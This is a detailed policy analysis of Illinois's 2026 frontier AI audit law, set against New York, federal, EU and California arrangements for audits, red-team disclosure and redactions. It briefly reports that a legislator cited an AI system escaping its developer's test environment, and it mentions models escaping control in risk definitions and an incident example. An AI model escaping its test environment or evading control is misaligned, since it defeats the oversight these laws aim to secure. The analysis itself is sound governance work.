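Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and to publish the auditor's report, even if it is unfavourable. The developers will still choose the auditor, but they will no longer decide whether an outside examination takes place, as they did in the voluntary assessments of 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315, or SB 315), on 6 July 2026 with representatives of Anthropic present, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

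### Which developers and which duties

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a company can't easily avoid the duty by moving its model into a small subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

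The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send state officials regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Section 10 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or escapes control.

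The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the Act's duties outside Section 10, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours and not retaliating against whistleblowers.

### From the audit to the published report

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result.

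The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. It must also name the people involved and describe the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

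Law firms disagree about what the developer must then publish. Crowell & Moring mentions only a "high-level summary" that the developer must post, and says the report goes to officials on request. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes redacted summaries for the public and full reports for officials. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both describe a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

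The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly supports the last reading. Section 10(d)(4) requires the developer to post both documents on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must also send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Officials therefore receive the same version as everyone else. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer is only required to keep a copy, while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. However, the Act exempts any unredacted copy held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

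A developer that fails to commission an audit, publish a compliant report or follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest the Act covers. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

### What the public learns about red-team tests

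Because this is a compliance audit, the auditor doesn't have to test a model, and the report doesn't have to include any red-team results.

Test results are more likely to appear in the transparency report, which a large developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer writes the summary and doesn't have to publish the evaluators' own report. For models it uses only internally, the developer sends the summaries to the emergency management agency, by default every three months, and they are exempt from public-records requests.

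The audit could still make these summaries more reliable. An auditor who reads the full assessment behind a transparency report can see whether the developer left out the worst result. If a red team got dangerous answers from a model in 40 of 100 attempts and the developer reported only that "safeguards performed well", the auditor could describe this as a material deviation.

The duty to summarize applies to assessments that a developer conducts under its framework. A developer worried about a bad result could commission a red team separately, as private research, and argue that the duty didn't apply. The ban on misleading statements would limit what the developer could claim in public, but the developer might not have to mention the test. Compliance audits are compulsory, so the Illinois rule can't reduce their number, but it could lead developers to run some red-team tests outside the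 framework.

### Passing by promising little

A developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides how hard the audit will be to pass. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2028, and its framework promises to assess the risk of biological weapons before release "as appropriate". Two employees spend two days on the assessment and file a note.

In its framework, Developer B promises to give an outside red team 20 working days and to retest every serious flaw before release. B then brings its launch forward, gives the team 14 days and retests four of the five serious flaws the team found.

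A's auditor finds the note and concludes that A has substantially complied. B's auditor finds two broken promises. If the auditor considers them material, B must publish a report describing them, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A faces no penalty for its assessment, although its model had two days of testing and B's had 14.

B's report would still be useful, because customers would learn that B released a model without retesting a serious flaw. But anyone who compared only the two verdicts would think A was the safer developer. A's employees may have missed all five flaws, and its audit would not show that.

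B can avoid the problem the following year by promising the red team "adequate time". *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that several developers' frameworks already contain promises too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" seek outside advice.

Section 10(a) lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the developer defines its danger thresholds and uses outside assessors. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section, so a strict auditor could conclude that "as appropriate" doesn't describe an approach and that the framework itself falls short. But the Act sets no minimum number of tests or level of safety, and a developer would probably dispute the finding.

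### How developers and auditors might respond

No developer has yet gone through an audit under the Act, so the predictions here are based on the Act's text and on experience with other rules. The Act does more to limit narrow audits and excessive redactions than to limit weak frameworks and delay.

Developers will probably replace some precise promises in their frameworks with vaguer ones, or stop adding precise ones. The main restraint is Section 10(b)(2), which requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and to justify it. Outsiders can then compare the versions, and a developer that replaced a promise of 20 days of testing with one of "adequate time" would have to explain why. However, nobody has to approve the change. Developers are most likely to make such revisions in 2027, before an auditor has anything to check.

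Section 10(a) makes it harder for a developer to leave out an internal model by reading the scope narrowly, because its framework must apply to its frontier models and cover the risks of using them internally. The emergency management agency must also publish a list of the large developers registered with it, so outsiders will know of companies that must be audited, which they don't for New York City employers.

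Some details of the Act leave gaps. The list names companies but not their models. The computing threshold could exclude a small model trained to imitate a larger one, though the first version of New York's law expressly covered such models. The Act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews. An auditor could hardly judge whether safety managers have real authority without talking to them. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers may at least notice if there were no interviews.

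The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and no clause sets a deadline for the auditor to finish. The developer has to "annually retain" an auditor, which it could do late in the year. Suppose it skips a promised test on 10 January 2028 and hires an auditor on 1 December. If the work takes three months and the exchange of drafts another three, the final report arrives on 1 June 2029. The public might not learn of the skipped test until 1 July, almost 18 months after it was due. The developer doesn't have to disclose when it hired the auditor or first saw a draft.

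Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, so that developers can find and fix problems. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish a trial audit, even if a developer repeats it every year, so developers would have an unofficial remediation period with no time limit. A trial audit could lead to real fixes, or it could just teach staff which records an auditor will ask for.

Section 10(g) allows only redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, or because it is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret. Anthropic's promised terms for embedded evaluators would allow redactions for commercial sensitivity. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction under section 10(g) as far as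 it safely can.

But the developer redacts the report. The attorney general could sue over excessive redactions, but would have to suspect them from the redacted copy. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to tell readers whether the redactions matter, and the developer's confidentiality terms could forbid it. If OpenAI's terms with METR are a guide, developers will mostly remove evidence and leave the conclusions. Developers also write the summary, though falsely claiming compliance in it could bring a penalty under Section 10(f).

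Section 10(d) bans auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or taking success fees, and the report must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules wouldn't have prevented the lenient auditing in Gujarat, where auditors could want a factory's repeat business without having a stake in it. An Illinois developer can change auditors every year for any reason. The Act doesn't license auditors, limit how long they serve or say whether consultancy fees count as a financial interest.

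In the short term, a shortage of auditors may matter more than their leniency. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits. The shortage would give a strict auditor less to fear from losing a client, but it would also make it easier for a developer to justify hiring a weak auditor.

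Section 10(d)(2) requires the auditor to reach a view on substantial compliance and sign it. It doesn't define "substantially" or "material", or specify how certain the auditor must be. DLA Piper notes that "internal controls" is also undefined. Auditors will probably adopt the client's own benchmarks and add disclaimers, as the accounting firms did under the Digital Services Act. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it preserves remedies under other laws and gives auditors no immunity, so auditors will have reason to word their reports cautiously.

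### How New York dropped its audit

The Illinois audit clause closely follows one that New York considered a year earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, included a yearly audit requirement when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. The first version of the Illinois clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, copied much of the RAISE Act's wording. A rewritten *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, filed on 19 May, contained the audit terms that became law.

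| | New York, March 2025 | Illinois, 11 May 2026 | Illinois, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | When the law takes effect | 2027 | 2028 |
| Faults the report must describe | Any the auditor identifies | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| What the developer publishes | Redacted report | Redacted report | Redacted report and summary |
| Deadline for publication | None | None | 30 days from receipt |
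| What officials can see | Unredacted report | Report with only the cuts federal law requires | Redacted report |
| Ban on financial interests and success fees | No | No | Yes |

The rewrite thus set a deadline for publication but gave officials less than the first draft had. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the safety group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency. It is unclear who asked for which change. Limiting the report to material deviations has the benefit of protecting an ambitious developer from having trivial lapses published.

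New York legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act in an amendment before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated her changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Open States records that the Senate amended the bill on 3 and 9 June 2025 and passed it on 12 June, so one of those two amendments probably removed the requirement.

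Hochul then proposed replacing the whole bill with the wording of a weaker California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, but not the audit requirement. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Other accounts differ. The NYU Stern Center writes that New York initially passed an audit requirement and that negotiators quietly removed it after months of heavy industry influence. WTOP News describes the New York law as requiring a single audit. Latham & Watkins' comparison of the state laws lists no audit requirement in New York, which fits MultiState's account. Industry did lobby against the bill. Gounardes's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), mentions millions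 in lobbying by large technology firms, but it doesn't show that lobbying caused the removal of the audit requirement.

New York may also require something similar under a later State Senate bill, S. 10373, which would have outside verifiers report every year on whether developers followed their frameworks. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state would set the minimum contents of the reports and the redactions allowed in summaries. Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, and it leaves most of the details of report contents and redactions to auditors and developers.

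### Who supported the Illinois audit and who opposed it

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout its passage, and the House approved it 110 to 0. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, praised the bill's "enforceable accountability". OpenAI called it one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI also released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of Illinois, California and New York.

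Companies can more easily support an audit that checks them against promises they wrote themselves, though these two companies' support doesn't prove that the audit is weak. Both may also hope that similar state laws will become a national standard. The Act lets a developer follow a federal law instead if that law requires equivalent audits.

Several industry groups opposed the bill or its audit clause. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also called the audit requirement premature. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

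The NYU Stern Center argues that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop standards. It also considers the task modest, since the law requires only a compliance audit. That answers part of TechNet's objection. Auditors can check whether a test took place, but they have no agreed standard for deciding whether skipping part of it was "material", which is the kind of judgment TechNet had in mind.

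Safety advocates mostly wanted the bill to go further. Secure AI supported the audit requirement, while Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that advocates considered the bill only a first step. The NYU Stern Center wants other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves, which would stop Developer A from passing with a two-day assessment. It also suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

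The agency must report to the legislature by 1 January 2029 and every year after that, including any changes to the Act it recommends. If developers hire their first auditors late in 2028, the agency will have to write its first report before it has seen any audits.

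## The federal bill, the European code and California: separate reports for officials and the public

Illinois officials will receive the same redacted audit report as everyone else. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead give a federal official the full text and the public a redacted copy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the European Union's code for AI models, officials and the public also get separate versions of reports.

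A customer deciding whether to use a model may only need to know that a safeguard failed, while an official may need to know how it failed. Separate reports can serve both without publishing a method attackers could copy. But outsiders then depend on officials to act on details that only officials can see.

### Two examinations of the same company

The bill requires a yearly compliance audit of "large frontier developers", which it defines as companies that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, including the 30 days allowed for publication and whether the developer "substantially complied". The federal auditor would have the right to interview staff and examine systems, while the Illinois law mentions only "materials".

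A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. That would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising little. The Under Secretary could, for example, reject a promise to test for biological risk "as appropriate".

A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months, would also have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to conduct a second examination. The organization would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company, so a developer could get a bad report even if it had kept all its promises.

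The standard requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. The model meets the standard if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5 percent. Nobody can measure that chance with confidence, so two honest organizations could estimate 0.1 percent and 1 percent and reach opposite verdicts. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said at a panel in December 2026 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

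### What the public would see

The verification organization would report at least every six months, sending the full text to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore couldn't hold back a finished report while disputing its contents. Section 5 of the bill doesn't specify whether the organization may show the developer a draft first.

Suppose a report arrives on 10 January. By 24 January the developer must tell the organization how it will correct any faults, and by 31 January the organization must say whether those plans are adequate. By 9 February the developer must send the Under Secretary a follow-up report that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

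| Document | Under Secretary | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | Full text | Summary and redacted copy |
| Assessment by the verification organization | Full text | Summary and redacted copy |
| Developer's follow-up report, with the organization's opinion of its plans | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Supplemental report if an earlier finding no longer holds | Full text | No duty to publish |

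So the public would learn what was wrong, but not necessarily whether the developer had agreed to fix it. Customers would have to wait for the next assessment or rely on the developer's own account.

The gap for supplemental reports is more serious. If the organization learns that a safeguard it approved no longer works, it must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. If it did so on 1 March in the example, the developer could still leave the favourable January report on its website. The next regular report would be due by 10 July and public by 9 August, more than five months after officials learned that the earlier one was wrong. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a notice beside the old report saying that its conclusion no longer holds, even if the reasons stayed confidential.

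Journalists couldn't fill these gaps with a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, because the bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary. The exemption doesn't mention copies held by the US attorney general or by state attorneys general, who may opt in to receive reports. FOIA's Exemption 4 would probably protect any commercial information in the federal copies. The state copies would fall under state records laws.

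### Redactions and confidential annexes

Under subsection (m), the public version of an assessment may leave out information only as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". It must describe what kind of material was left out and why.

The Illinois law has no separate ground for redacting risk-prevention mechanisms. This ground could cover a lot, since those mechanisms are much of what the organization assesses. Suppose a report describes a filter that missed 12 of 40 requests for help with a pathogen, all 12 in the same language. The developer has a good reason to remove the name of the language, which would help attackers. It might also try to remove the 12 failures by arguing that they reveal how well the filter works.

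The federal bill provides a better check on such cuts than Illinois does. The Under Secretary already has the full report and can compare the two versions. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can request a review of any cut they consider too broad, and the Under Secretary must finish the review within 30 days. A developer that fails to publish a properly redacted report risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $30 million over 30 days. The Illinois maximum is $1 million for a first violation.

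Neither members of the public nor the verification organization can ask for a review. The organization may refer violations to the attorney general, presumably including excessive redaction. But the bill doesn't give it a right to tell readers whether the redactions matter, as METR told readers after its work at OpenAI.

The compliance audit has weaker protection. Section 4 contains no similar procedure for reviewing redactions. The Under Secretary would receive the full report, but the attorney general, who would have to sue over a violation, would be entitled only to the redacted one.

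Subsection (m) also lets the public version omit a confidential annex. Organizations will probably put their most frank comments there, which may make the main report blander. That could still be better than a single public report that left those comments out altogether. The public version could state how many findings the annex contained and how serious they were, so that readers would know how much they were missing.

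### A licence that depends on having warned officials

The bill's most unusual incentive is its rule for revoking licences. The Under Secretary must write regulations under which a verification organization loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the risk standard. The organization can keep its licence by proving that it reported the fault and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them.

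A finding that the safeguards were inadequate is enough for an organization to lose its licence, even if nobody was hurt. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this kind of verification, praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". An organization that approves a bad model to please a client would risk its whole business.

The rule should make organizations more candid, but it may also lead them to report every doubt. An example with invented figures shows how both could happen. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million. A warning that the client doesn't mind costs the organization $100,000 in extra work, while one that would delay a launch costs it $2 million on average, because the client might hire someone else next time. The table shows how likely a fault must be before the organization gains by reporting it.

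| Type of warning | If officials would discover every real fault | If they would discover one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Client doesn't mind | 0.2% | 2% |
| Might lose the client | 4% | 40% |

If officials discover every fault, the organization reports even those that are unlikely to be real. If they discover only one in ten, it still reports unlikely faults that don't bother the client, but not a fault that has a 30 percent chance of being real and would delay the launch. The same licence rule could therefore produce too many harmless warnings and too few important ones.

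Other parts of the bill limit this. The lead assessor must certify that the report omits no material information, and the organization must not knowingly omit any. The organization also couldn't protect its licence with a long list of vague worries, because it has to show that it identified the relevant fault and recommended an adequate correction.

But the requirement to recommend adequate corrections gives the organization a reason to recommend the most expensive correction available and to call any lesser plan inadequate. The organization can lose its licence if the developer makes the recommended correction and it doesn't work, and is safer if the developer refuses to make it. The developer also pays for the correction. Developers may come to treat such advice as self-protection and ignore it, even when it is right.

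The Under Secretary could reduce defensive reporting by requiring organizations to rank their findings and state how confident they are in each. After a few years, officials could check how often the faults that an organization called "likely" turned out to be real, and an organization that called everything likely would have a poor record.

Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only three organizations could assess the largest developers, removing one might leave several companies without an assessor. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke a licence after making the necessary finding, but could avoid making that finding if worried about a shortage. The bill encourages more organizations to enter the market by letting them subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on the market's capacity and independence.

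The bill would protect verification organizations from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would give the organizations less reason to word their reports cautiously, but also less reason to assess models carefully, which makes the threat of losing their licence more important. The firms that do the yearly compliance audits wouldn't be protected.

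### Who should choose and pay the verifier

The developer would choose and pay its verification organization. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also published, calls this conflict of interest a key design flaw. According to Keith, Utah legislators are also considering how to deal with companies that select and pay their own auditors, and whether to make audits compulsory.

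The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make verification organizations report where their money comes from. An applicant for a licence must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. But section 5 doesn't limit how long an organization may serve a client, or stop a developer from replacing an organization after a bad report. The bill bans success fees for the compliance auditor but not for verification organizations, so the Under Secretary would have to add that ban.

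In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest under random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, which suggests that these details matter. The bill allows something close to the repeat measurements, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or check earlier findings. If officials used this power often and gave the work to a different organization, they would find more of the faults that the first one had withheld. That would move the first organization from the right-hand column of the table above towards the left.

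AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay claims with its own money, so it would want an accurate assessment. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer already charges plants less if INPO rates them highly. But an insurer cares mainly about losses its policy covers. If the policy paid at most $10 billion, a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost the insurer no more than a $10 billion one. The insurer might also keep its assessments private, so compulsory insurance wouldn't replace a publication rule.

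Brundage and colleagues support giving auditors confidential access to a company's internal information, which is one argument for two versions of a report. They also look to the PCAOB as an example of how to oversee AI auditors. A similar body would inspect samples of the auditors' work, as the PCAOB does with accounting firms, instead of waiting for an AI model to fail. The Under Secretary could do much of this under the bill, but would need enough expert staff to repeat difficult tests and recognize weak ones.

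### Why officials might not act

Officials who receive a bad report may not have the power to do anything about it. The federal bill penalizes a developer for failing to hire a verification organization, refusing access or withholding a report, but Section 5 sets no penalty for rejecting the organization's recommendations. A developer could reply that it had no plans to fix a fault, and the organization could call that response inadequate, without the developer breaking the law.

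The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model by emergency order, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An organization that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Many serious faults would not pose a risk imminent enough for such an order. The bill also calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might give the Under Secretary more power, though the phrase appears in a list about overseeing verification organizations.

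Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix gaps early. On 19 November 2026, Trahan outlined changes that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

Officials with enough power to act may still prefer not to. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and make the final decision on emergency orders, so one political appointee could stop the government from acting. A recent case at the department shows why some people might distrust that arrangement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers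 contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

The newspaper published new allegations about Megaspeed in late October 2026, and on 23 November the Commerce Department added the company to its list of businesses subject to export restrictions. Publicity may have made officials act sooner, but the new reports also raised national security concerns, so the department had other reasons to act.

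Bank supervisors provide better evidence, because after a law made their orders public, they issued them sooner. Officials do sometimes act on confidential findings, as the NRC did when INPO's concerns led it to shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. But the NRC had the power to close the plant, and the Under Secretary would have no comparable power over an unsafe model that posed no imminent danger.

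The bill provides some protection against a passive federal official by involving state attorneys general, who could sue developers for violations if they opt in. It is unclear whether they would see full assessments, because subsection (k) lets them receive the reports that organizations send to the Under Secretary, while subsection (j) requires developers to send the attorneys general redacted ones. If they received the full text, a federal official who ignored a serious finding would know that a state official might act on it.

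Incident reports would be more secret than assessments. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence, and the yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymized totals. It might show, for example, that three models had escaped control, but not which companies had built them. Yet in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, referred to an AI system that had recently escaped its developer's test environment and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

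### Europe's full reports and public summaries

Developers can sign the European Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. For each such model, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer gives the office any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

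The public gets at most a summary of the developer's report. The developer publishes it only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. This exception is broader than the Illinois law's exception for trade secrets.

The European code differs from the American bill mainly in who writes the reports. Under the code, the developer writes both the full version and the summary, so it can admit to officials that a test was inconclusive and tell the public only that the test took place. Only the AI Office could notice the omission. Under the American bill, the developer also writes a summary but must publish the verification organization's own text beside it.

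The exception for developers that can't find evaluators could also affect the terms they offer. A developer that offered only two weeks and limited access might find no qualified evaluator willing to take the job. The AI Office could ask what terms it had offered, but customers usually couldn't. Publishing the terms would show whether the offer was serious.

### California's laws and the White House accord

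California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't require an outside audit. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish frameworks and transparency reports, and they report serious incidents to state officials. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The purpose is partly to collect evidence for better laws later. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

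Verification is the weaker half of this plan, since officials can't easily check a company's claims without outside evaluators who have access. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

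On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that could help with evaluation. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text with the date of the governor's approval, although AI Frontiers says the bill failed. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 the first state framework of its kind.

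These descriptions include no requirement that developers hire a verifier. The laws may help careful companies find a competent verifier and help customers recognize a reputable one, but a developer worried about its results can choose not to commission an assessment.

Legal benefits could lead more developers to volunteer for testing. A Connecticut pilot lets the state approve up to five verification organizations, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court but would not fully protect them. Such a benefit also gives developers a reason to look for the verifier most likely to pass them.

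The White House has also encouraged outside auditing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it.

| Arrangement | Who must examine the developer | What officials get | What the public gets |
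|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Compliance auditor and licensed verification organization | Full reports, follow-up and supplemental reports | Summaries and redacted reports |
| European code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer's full report and available evaluator reports | Developer's summary, where necessary |
| Illinois | Compliance auditor | Redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
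| California's SB 53 | Nobody from outside | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Framework and transparency reports |

### Whether the federal bill will pass

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

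Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but a Republican president can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain. None of the three panelists Keith quotes was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

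The federal bill could prevent Illinois from ever receiving an audit report under its own law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on frontier developers in areas that include outside auditing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to hire their first federal compliance auditors, so the clause could cancel the first Illinois audits before any federal audits replaced them.

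Trahan's revision would instead preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had published only a summary of the revision by 29 November. Developers and states could still disagree about which law was more protective. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's legal duties, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while the federal bill gives officials more evidence and provides for a review of whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough.
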